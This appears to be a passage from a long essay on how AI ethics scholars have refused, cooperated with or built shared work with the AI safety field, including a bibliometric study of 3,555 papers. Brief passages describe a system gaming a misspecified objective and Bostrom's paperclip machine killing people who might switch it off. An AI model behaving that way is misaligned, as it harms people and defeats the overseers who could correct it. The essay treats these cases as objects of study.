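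Lazar and Nelson accepted much of the safety advocates' case. According to the summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they called AI potentially transformative and wanted to reduce both its current and future dangers. They objected that the prevailing technical agenda could not settle what companies should be accountable for or how society should govern the technology. They wanted safety work to account for AI's wider effects on society and the values of many different groups, an approach Lazar calls sociotechnical AI safety in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. For example, a model that reliably follows its operator's instructions may be safe in the technical sense even if the people whose benefit claims it assesses cannot appeal.

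Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding 2024) reports that much of the discussion was about who gets to decide how a model should behave. Researchers from Google DeepMind had held in-person focus groups with members of four groups marginalised in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a language model, which differed in important ways from the rules developers had written. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for training a model. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

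Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued at the workshop that safety theory itself gives a reason to include more people. Suppose people's welfare depends on several features of the world, but the designers of an AI system can measure only some of them and tell the system to maximise those. The system can improve the measured features by taking resources from the unmeasured ones, and the loss will not show in its score. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, this process eventually leads to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by people's true standards. Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the proof so that each feature stood for something a different group cares about. On this reading, a group the designers leave out ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. Members of the audience replied that the proof treats the features as independent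 of one another, and that the conclusion might not hold if they are linked.

Other speakers proposed tools. Shalaleh Rismani, of the research institute Mila, presented a method from safety engineering in which analysts identify the losses people want to avoid, map who controls each part of the system, and then look for actions that could lead to those losses. The method works only if the analysts already know which losses matter, which is hard for a chatbot that people use for almost anything. Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford, presented an index that rates developers on 100 indicators of transparency. No developer disclosed how its flagship model affected the people who used it or were subject to it.

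These proposals would require AI companies to give others a say in decisions they now make alone and to disclose information they now keep private, which is far more than the phrase "sociotechnical safety" suggests. Companies could easily fall short. Workshop participants questioned whether the Google DeepMind study could give a model's rules any democratic legitimacy, because a leading developer had run the study and its researchers had still written the rules.

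### Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were at first closer to the scholars who refused to cooperate. In March 2023, in a newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, they criticised the pause letter for dwelling on speculative dangers, such as machines making all jobs obsolete, and neglecting real ones, such as people's reliance on inaccurate tools and companies' exploitation of workers. After the extinction statement appeared that May, Narayanan, Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard published a reply that questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority.

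Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, offered a broader alternative to the safety advocates' picture of the future by comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that a long chain of events separates a new AI capability from its effect on society, and that the benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. Companies must turn the capability into a product, other organisations must change how they work, and regulators may intervene. Each step gives people a chance to influence the outcome, so the speed at which laboratories improve their models matters less than safety advocates think.

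Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its abilities. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known among safety researchers, who in 2021 published a scenario of AI's progress up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were very accurate, but most of those about society were not, as he later conceded. They therefore want institutions that can respond to surprises, an approach they call resilience.

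In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the slow spread of new technology offers little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Their case on misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They opposed most attempts to keep powerful models out of circulation, which they compared to nuclear non-proliferation without a physical bottleneck like uranium for governments to guard. Rivals can match the leading models within months, they wrote, so the restrictions would constantly erode.

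They did not reject every special measure. They asked three questions about each one:

- whether it restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm;
- whether it burdens people other than those who would do the harm;
- whether it bypasses the normal democratic process.

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the justification has to be. They accepted companies' voluntary commitments to test new models before release, because such tests could give defenders time to prepare. They called export controls on AI chips a modest measure, though not a very effective way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

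Narayanan (2026) set a limit on this position in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI starting to improve itself. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards that point. In the founders' first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The three founders distanced themselves from people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they put some of the AI industry's strongest critics in that group because those critics concentrate on slowing the technology. They were equally critical of people who defend existing professions and institutions as ends in themselves, citing resistance to self-driving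 cars as an example.

That second criticism sets them apart from many of the refusers. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, and suggested that society had merely become used to fraud. Watters, who writes about educational technology, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that "doomers" exaggerate what AI can do and underestimate people's ability to respond. But she thinks the word "normal" makes AI seem like the next step in inevitable progress, and she wants people to feel free to refuse it.

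Watters concedes that this may be a "very ungenerous reading", and in one respect it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that rejecting technological determinism is one of their core premises, and their whole argument about deployment assumes that people can choose. Her objection is stronger against their attitude to those choices. They mostly want to remove the obstacles to useful AI, while Watters thinks some of those obstacles are worth keeping.

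### What they agreed with the AI 2027 authors

*AI 2027*, a forecast co-written by Kokotajlo that also appeared in April 2025, describes how AI could automate AI research and then reach superintelligence within a few years. The forecasters replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where they called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". They expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which any list of things it could not do would be out of date. In a section of their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

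In July 2025 Kapoor and one of the forecasters attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where the participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed to find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then drafted a text that the two sides revised until each was satisfied with it. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published the result in November. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They agree on eleven points:

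- AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.
- AI systems will probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks.
- They may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
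- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Today's AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers better.
- Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
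- Rapid self-improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

They left several questions open:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon, because it requires a feedback loop with the real world | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, limit the gains | Capabilities rise explosively |
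| How much depends on alignment? | It helps, but so do other ways of controlling AI | It is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail |
| What do benchmark scores show about real work? | Little; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | More, especially about the automation of AI research |
| When will AI become reliable at everyday tasks? | Probably much later than ten years from now | Probably within ten years |

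The agreement on policy is stronger than the agreement on forecasts. Audits, disclosure and government expertise were also on Arnold and Toner's list, and both sides want them whatever their views on superintelligence. The forecasts are already in doubt. In their first point, the authors assumed that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and others wrote in their newsletter of "mounting evidence" that agents could do so on certain kinds of tasks. The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical proofs that AI found in 2026 make that doubtful, although people guided some of the work.

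For a scholar of present harms, the main drawback of the joint text is what it omits. None of its eleven points concerns discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers. It calls for auditors to test whether systems are safe, but it would not require them to check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women. Narayanan and Kapoor gave up none of their views to reach the agreement, but the discussion was mostly about the other side's concerns.

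### Contributors to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report raises the problem of cooperation on a larger scale. Governments commissioned it after their 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, who signed both of that year's appeals. The report summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

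The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) include several people known for research on fairness and accountability. Deborah Raji, lead author of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, and Kapoor were in the writing group, while Narayanan and Nelson were senior advisers. Kapoor, Narayanan and Nelson have the same roles in the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but Raji is not on its list of contributors. The list gives no reason, and people leave such projects for many reasons other than protest. Lazar is not among the writers or senior advisers of either edition.

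Other contributors to the second edition had tried to bring the two fields together. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the terms "near-term" and "long-term", was one of its two lead writers. Rismani, who had presented the safety-engineering method at Stanford, was a core writer, and Kasirzadeh and Charlotte Stix were in the writing group.

Contributors' influence depended on their role. The writers, led by Bengio, jointly had full discretion over the content. Senior advisers commented on a draft, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. The contributors to the first edition added that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but did not specify who disagreed about what. A person's name on the list is therefore only weak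 evidence that they agree with any particular passage.

The second edition drops the first edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, environmental damage, copyright and the concentration of the AI market. Bengio explains in the foreword that, after "extensive consultation", the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. The second edition still covers labour markets and human autonomy. For fairness and privacy, Bengio and colleagues point to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel.

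This division of labour is defensible, since evidence about the newest systems is scarce and a shorter list of subjects allows closer study. But the most capable models also learn from human text and assess people, so bias remains a problem in them. The change removed the topic of bias from a document that governments use to decide which risks deserve attention.

### Whether cooperation changes anything

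The narrower scope of the second edition is the clearest evidence against selective cooperation. The edition dropped bias even though three of the four scholars were still involved and others with similar interests had joined them. That does not show that their presence was useless. Nobody has published a record of the consultation, so outsiders cannot tell whether these scholars opposed or supported the change. It is also impossible to tell what the first edition would have covered without them.

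Cooperation has more visibly affected the vocabulary of AI policy. The US National AI Advisory Committee urged the country's AI Safety Institute to treat safety as "an expansive field" that includes broader societal concerns. In a November 2023 speech, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and vulnerable groups as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was not reassured by this broad definition, observing that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

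Some safety researchers have also adopted the term "sociotechnical", with mixed results. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites Lazar and Nelson and takes up their approach. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, David Krueger argued that safety is not purely a technical problem, but he still defined it as reducing the risk of human extinction. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who wrote for both editions of the international report, has gone further. He borrows Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety "is not a model property", and adds that AI companies benefit from presenting catastrophic risk as a technical problem that they are best placed to solve. His position is close to that of the refusers, although safety researchers regard him as one of their own.

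Bommasani's career suggests that cooperation can also shape the law. By his own account, he was lead author of a report on frontier AI for the state of California that led to the first American laws on the subject, and he was one of the independent experts who chaired the work on the European Union's code of practice. In both places he contributed to the text that governments relied on, which no outside critic had done.

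The refusers worry that participation benefits the organisers more than the contributors. A long and varied list of contributors makes a document look like the judgement of the whole field, and few readers will notice the disclaimer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a similar danger when the two groups work side by side, because one may use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its methods or priorities. At the Stanford workshop, Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at Oxford, warned that including more people can leave the structures that harm them intact. For example, companies could invite critics from poorer countries to a meeting and continue to rely on cheap labour in those countries.

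Png nevertheless favoured taking part in decisions, because those with power over the process also define what counts as a risk. If critics stay away, people who do not share their concerns will define it. Staying away does not fully protect a scholar's name either, as the pause letter's citation of *Stochastic Parrots* showed. Each refusal also matters more because few people connect the two fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of the papers they studied accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers.

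How much a scholar gains from cooperating depends largely on who controls the final text. Narayanan and Kapoor could rewrite their joint essay until it represented their views, and could have withdrawn if it never did. The remaining disagreements appeared under their names. A senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report has no such veto, and one who wants the next edition to cover bias again will have to persuade Bengio and the writers. Advisers who fail could at least publish their objections, so that readers don't mistake their involvement for agreement.

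## Scholars who accepted the offer and built shared work

Some scholars have gone beyond supporting particular measures and tried to build theories, research programmes and organisations that serve both fields. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and now also at Google DeepMind, has supplied much of the theory. She has co-written papers for FAccT and AIES on governments' use of targeted advertising, the risks of image generators and how generative AI can wrong people as sources of knowledge.

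### How ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

Brauner and Chan argued that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further, claiming that present harms could themselves cause the catastrophe.

She calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis. In it, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It eliminates people because they might switch it off and because it can use the atoms in their bodies. The philosopher Toby Ord made suddenness part of the definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

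Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which nobody recovers. She borrows the steps from systems analysis, which engineers and ecologists use to study how parts of a whole affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads along connections and grows as each failure causes others, until it pushes the whole system past a threshold. Climate change works similarly, since each greenhouse gas emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

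Her worked example is set in 2040 and describes several problems, none of which would end civilisation by itself. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and linked them into networks that can attack power grids. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens, who have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trading algorithms react to one another so quickly that markets have become unstable.

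Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down the fragile financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful for anyone to restore order easily. Small errors in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications become serious in the turmoil. Governments with crises at home cannot organise a common response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. A society with stable markets and trusted institutions would also have suffered badly, but it could have repaired the damage.

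### What the accumulative argument needs to be true

This argument works only if harms in different areas make one another worse and build up faster than people can repair them. The weakened system must also have a threshold beyond which a limited shock spreads almost everywhere, and the resulting collapse must be permanent.

Kasirzadeh's claim about cascading failures is the best-supported part of her argument. She cites research on electrical grids and automated trading, where one fault has set off many others. Her claim that the damage would be permanent is much harder to establish. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. Her evidence is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can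 travel, but most economies recovered, so it counts against the claim that such a shock would be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is easier to defend and has most of the same practical consequences.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and helps governments see what to monitor. She acknowledges that researchers still lack good ways to identify when a disruption becomes critical, and she calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Her scenario makes a path to collapse imaginable but doesn't show how probable it is. She writes that there is "no inherent reason" to find it less plausible than the decisive view, but the lack of such a reason isn't evidence for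 either view.

Some present harms also matter much more than others in the scenario. The cyberattack, the market crash and the wars cause most of the damage. Discriminatory profiling deepens existing inequality, but the story would unfold in much the same way without it. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social risk has existential implications. Someone who studies biased hiring tools could accept her whole argument and gain little additional reason to do that work.

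Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Financial regulators already look for risks to the whole banking system this way. Under her plan, an agency that monitors surveillance or job losses would also help prevent a catastrophe.

### The case for critical bridging

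Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint research they call critical bridging, in which scholars work on shared problems while keeping their disagreements in view. They do not try to merge the communities or reconcile their worldviews, partly because they want to protect each field's independence and partly because their evidence comes from research papers. Papers can show that two groups are studying the same problem, but sociologists and anthropologists would have to do fieldwork to find out whether the groups could share institutions or settle their moral differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still expect joint problems to bring the communities closer over time, because the work may create new places for people from both fields to meet.

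Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five joint problems. They see the largest opportunity in working out what tests of AI systems can establish. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure, and that a test of a model's behaviour does not capture how the model affects the people who use it. Safety researchers have a similar worry about probes, which are small programs trained to read a model's internal activity. A probe might appear to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, but Levinstein and Herrmann, whose study Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, found that it might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

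In each case, someone makes the same mistake of attaching the wrong meaning to a real score. A joint account could set out what evidence a developer needs before claiming that a score shows a model is fair, honest or safe. Both fields would benefit without having to change their views of which danger is greatest.

Another of the five problems is that safeguards can conflict. Some methods of training language models to avoid toxic speech have biased the models against marginalised groups. For example, a filter may learn to treat the names of frequently abused groups as signs of abuse, and then block harmless text about those groups. Robustness and privacy can also conflict. A robust model is not easily misled by tampered inputs, and a private model reveals little about any individual in its training data. Researchers have proved that training a model to be both can be harder than training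 it to be only one.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of conflicts such as the one between reducing toxicity and avoiding bias, and of who bears the resulting harm. A team that measures only toxicity would count a biased filter as a success if it reduced toxicity, so these studies need people who look for both effects. The other joint problems concern the release of powerful models for anyone to download, the collective behaviour of AI systems that are each safe alone, and public oversight of the race between developers.

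The proposal has limits, most of which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh state themselves. They treat ethics and safety as two distinct fields for convenience. They leave out "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach of Lazar and Nelson, because they find it unclear how it differs in practice from other safety work. They also exclude social media and the online forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing. Most importantly, they did not study funding, lobbying or geopolitics. They allow that these may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields, in which case shared research problems will not end it.

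### Are there really two camps?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas think the quarrel persists partly because people keep describing it as a fight between two sides. In the stereotype, ethics scholars see only social problems and dismiss every advance in AI as hype, while safety researchers see only technical problems and care only about extinction. Bristow and colleagues describe these stereotypes at length to rebut them.

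They point out that people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. The answers may be correlated, but many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. The two-camp picture also leaves out security specialists, open-source developers, people in poorer countries, and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Both the political left and the political right include people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who don't.

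Bristow and colleagues worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people's opinions line up with the groups they belong to. Sorting makes opponents easier to stereotype and leaves fewer people with friends or opinions on both sides. They cite climate change and COVID-19 as problems on which this kind of division damaged society's response.

They acknowledge that the disagreement is real. They say it arguably stems in part from differing views on how probable out-of-control AI is, and that these lead to disputes about urgency, regulation and good faith. This limits their argument, because even if the boundary between the two groups is blurred, their core members can still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

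The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished a concept, such as justice, from the various conceptions people have of it. Scholars who distrust the safety movement's ideology can use this distinction to accept the general aim of preventing harm from AI while rejecting the conception that Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. On this view, an objectionable conception of AI safety is a reason to develop a better one.

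Bristow and colleagues make five proposals for managing the conflict:

- institutions should give different teams responsibility for different concerns;
- people from many disciplines and backgrounds should work together, as they have in open letters about deepfakes and legal protection for independent AI testers;
- researchers should test disputed claims where they can, including the claim that the two fields compete for attention and money;
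- individuals should act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong;
- developers and governments should create ways for the public to influence AI, such as citizens' assemblies.

The first proposal is close to the compartmentalized coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticise, because separate teams can easily overlook a conflict between their safeguards. Bristow and colleagues also expect progress in one field to be progress in the other, but the biased toxicity filters show that this is not always true.

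The surprising validator is the most original of the five, and the only one a scholar can carry out alone. It is meant to counter pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep quiet about their doubts because each believes nobody else in the group has any. An ethics scholar might acknowledge that some recent advances in AI are real. A safety researcher might criticise colleagues who belittle harms short of extinction, or ask them to stop quoting their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of disaster.

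According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics scholars want safety advocates to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Such talk can serve as advertising, help companies recruit staff, and lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Safety advocates could admit all this without lowering their estimate of the risk.

Speaking up in this way can be risky. Bristow and colleagues considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name. The method also becomes less effective with repetition, since a scholar who regularly praises the other side no longer surprises anyone. Despite the risk, Bristow and colleagues published a short version of their case in the proceedings of AIES 2024, the ethics field's own meeting.

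### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most ambitious attempt so far to give both fields a common institution. According to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation, a steering committee chaired by Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, when momentum from the Bletchley Park summit had stalled. The committee's members incorporated IASEAI as a non-profit that November. The association now has more than 2,000 members, promotes research on AI that is provably safe and ethical, and campaigns for enforceable rules to replace industry self-regulation.

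Some of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. The institute recommended a grant of $1.85 million to the association in a notice titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and another of $1.95 million in a July 2026 notice of the same title. Both grants are for general support rather than a particular project. How much influence the $3.8 million could buy depends on the association's other income.

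Even so, prominent ethics researchers take part in IASEAI. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors who rejected the pause letter in 2023, sits on its Council, which develops the association's policies. She is also listed as a committee member for FAccT's 2026 conference. The Council also includes Sasha Luccioni, Mitchell's colleague at Hugging Face, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was on the AIES steering committee in 2023. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined IASEAI as an affiliate.

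The Council is separate from the pause letter, so Mitchell's seat on it doesn't imply that she now approves of the letter. Some of the Council's work is on subjects that ethics researchers have studied for years. For example, Helen McElhinney, the director of CDAC Network, will chair a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. Mitchell's case suggests that a scholar can reject one text and still be willing to work with the people behind it.

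IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote by video link, and the speakers included Mitchell, AI industry critic Kate Crawford, and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark. The second conference, at UNESCO House in Paris in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. AAAI Press is handling the proceedings, so the association also gives researchers a place to publish.

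The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel at the second conference on AI, human values and social norms. Its speakers came from organisations such as the human-rights group WITNESS and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard parallel sessions that never meet as a mark of coexistence, and the panel could fit that pattern, since people can share a conference without working together. It would be better evidence of bridging if safety and ethics researchers submitted papers together or changed their methods after hearing one another.

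### What signatures can show

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a third major appeal, following the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. It called for the conditional ban on superintelligence that later appeared in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

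The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, citing Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. That breadth is little evidence of support among AI ethics scholars, and the published totals for the three appeals do not sort signatories by field. If 100 established FAccT and AIES authors had signed the superintelligence statement, they would make up less than 0.1% of the total. The share of established FAccT and AIES authors who signed each text would be more informative.

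Some endorsements cross the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies against democratic values, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in 2026. Endorsements have also gone the other way. In 2023 scholars at FAccT circulated a statement on the harms of AI, whose signatories included Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Abeba Birhane, then at the Mozilla Foundation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had studied the theory of misspecified objectives, and David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk at the Technion in Israel, also signed it.

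A public signature does not show why someone signed, as Whittaker's endorsement of the declaration illustrates. A scholar might sign the superintelligence statement out of fear of extinction, or because its demand for strong public support would give people outside AI companies a say in what those companies build. A missing name is even harder to interpret, since the person may have objected to the text, disliked the other signatories or never seen the statement.

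### Could bridging dilute disagreements worth keeping?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that by focusing on problems the fields can share, they may undervalue confrontation and separation. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative, who decides what "real" safety work is, and how money affects those judgments. Scholars who want to keep a collaboration friendly may stop asking such questions. They may also choose topics they easily agree on and neglect those where one side would have to give something up.

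Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reply that critical bridging keeps disagreements visible, and that some of these disagreements reflect differences in values that a healthy field should preserve. They call for a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts of values, so that joint work does not produce a "false consensus". They present bridging as one useful approach among several and say that confrontation or separation may be better in some circumstances.

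This is a good answer for research, because two teams can publish a paper that reports where they agree and sets out their objections to each other. It is less satisfactory for policy. Some researchers want powerful models to be free to download, so that a few companies do not control access to them. Others want to restrict their release because criminals could misuse them. Joint research could measure both dangers more accurately, but a government must still permit or forbid the release of a particular model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not say how the two fields should proceed when their proposals are incompatible.

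## How often each answer appears in research papers

Most research papers in AI ethics contain no answer to the offer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers from the two fields by how they engage with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. The few ethics papers that engage with AI safety are split almost evenly among those that reject its outlook, those that place its concerns beside their own, and those that try to connect the two fields while discussing their differences.

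### Two scores and four modes

The collection contains 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. They chose an even number of values so that the model could not default to a middle score in unclear cases.

The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses them, 2 if it only names or cites the other field in passing, 3 if these positions or tensions are a major theme, and 4 if they are its central topic.

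The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 if it uses techniques from both fields without connecting their concerns, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it develops a joint method, definition or policy proposal.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat scores of 1 and 2 as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high. The combinations give their four modes:

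| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 | about 3,370 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |

The totals leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

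These rules set a high bar for engagement, and sharing a subject with the other field is not enough to meet it. An ethics paper about training language models on human feedback, a standard technique in safety research, gets an engagement score of 1 unless it discusses what safety researchers think. A paper on biased lending that calls extinction a distraction in one sentence of its introduction would probably get a 2, which still counts as disengaged.

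A quarter of all ethics papers refer to AI safety or its literature, and 40% of all safety papers refer to AI ethics. Most of these papers still count as disengaged. These disengaged papers make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers.

### An almost even split among ethics papers

Only 71 ethics papers, about 4% of the total, fall outside the disengaged group. Of these, 26 confront AI safety, 24 coexist with it and 21 build bridges to it. If three papers moved from confrontation to bridging, bridging papers would outnumber confrontational ones. The counts therefore don't support the idea that ethics scholars who write about AI safety mostly reject it or mostly welcome it.

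The 92 safety papers that are not disengaged divide differently, with 48 coexisting with AI ethics, 38 bridging and only 6 confronting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, a statistically significant difference. Such sustained attacks are rare in both fields, however, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

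The imbalance fits Häggström's observation that safety researchers seldom complain about ethics scholars' work. It also fits the fact that safety advocates have made most of the proposals to combine the agendas, and a safety researcher can add fairness to a list of concerns without giving up anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the 48 coexisting safety papers may reflect recent calls for a sociotechnical approach without integrating the concerns of AI ethics very deeply.

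### How far to trust the labels

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

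The human judges then read the model's explanation wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own score if the explanation persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers outside the disengaged group fell from 172 to 163. Because the revised scores were not independent of the model's, the earlier, lower kappas are a better guide to how often people would disagree about where a paper belongs. A second reader would probably still find a gap as wide as 26 confrontational papers against 6, but might rank the three ethics counts differently.

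The check was also uneven, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read every paper that the model had flagged but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 that it had not flagged. If the model had missed real engagement in 1% of those, it would have missed about 34 papers, enough to increase the 163 by about a fifth. A random sample of 100 would have had a better than one-in-three chance of containing none of them. Errors on this scale could change the small categories considerably, though they would barely change the 95.4%.

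### What the engaged papers argue about

The two fields overlap mostly on the question of which values a machine should follow. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Many also deal with reward modelling, in which developers train a system on a learned estimate of what people want. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method of this kind to an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. Confrontational papers attack the same step, for example by questioning whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

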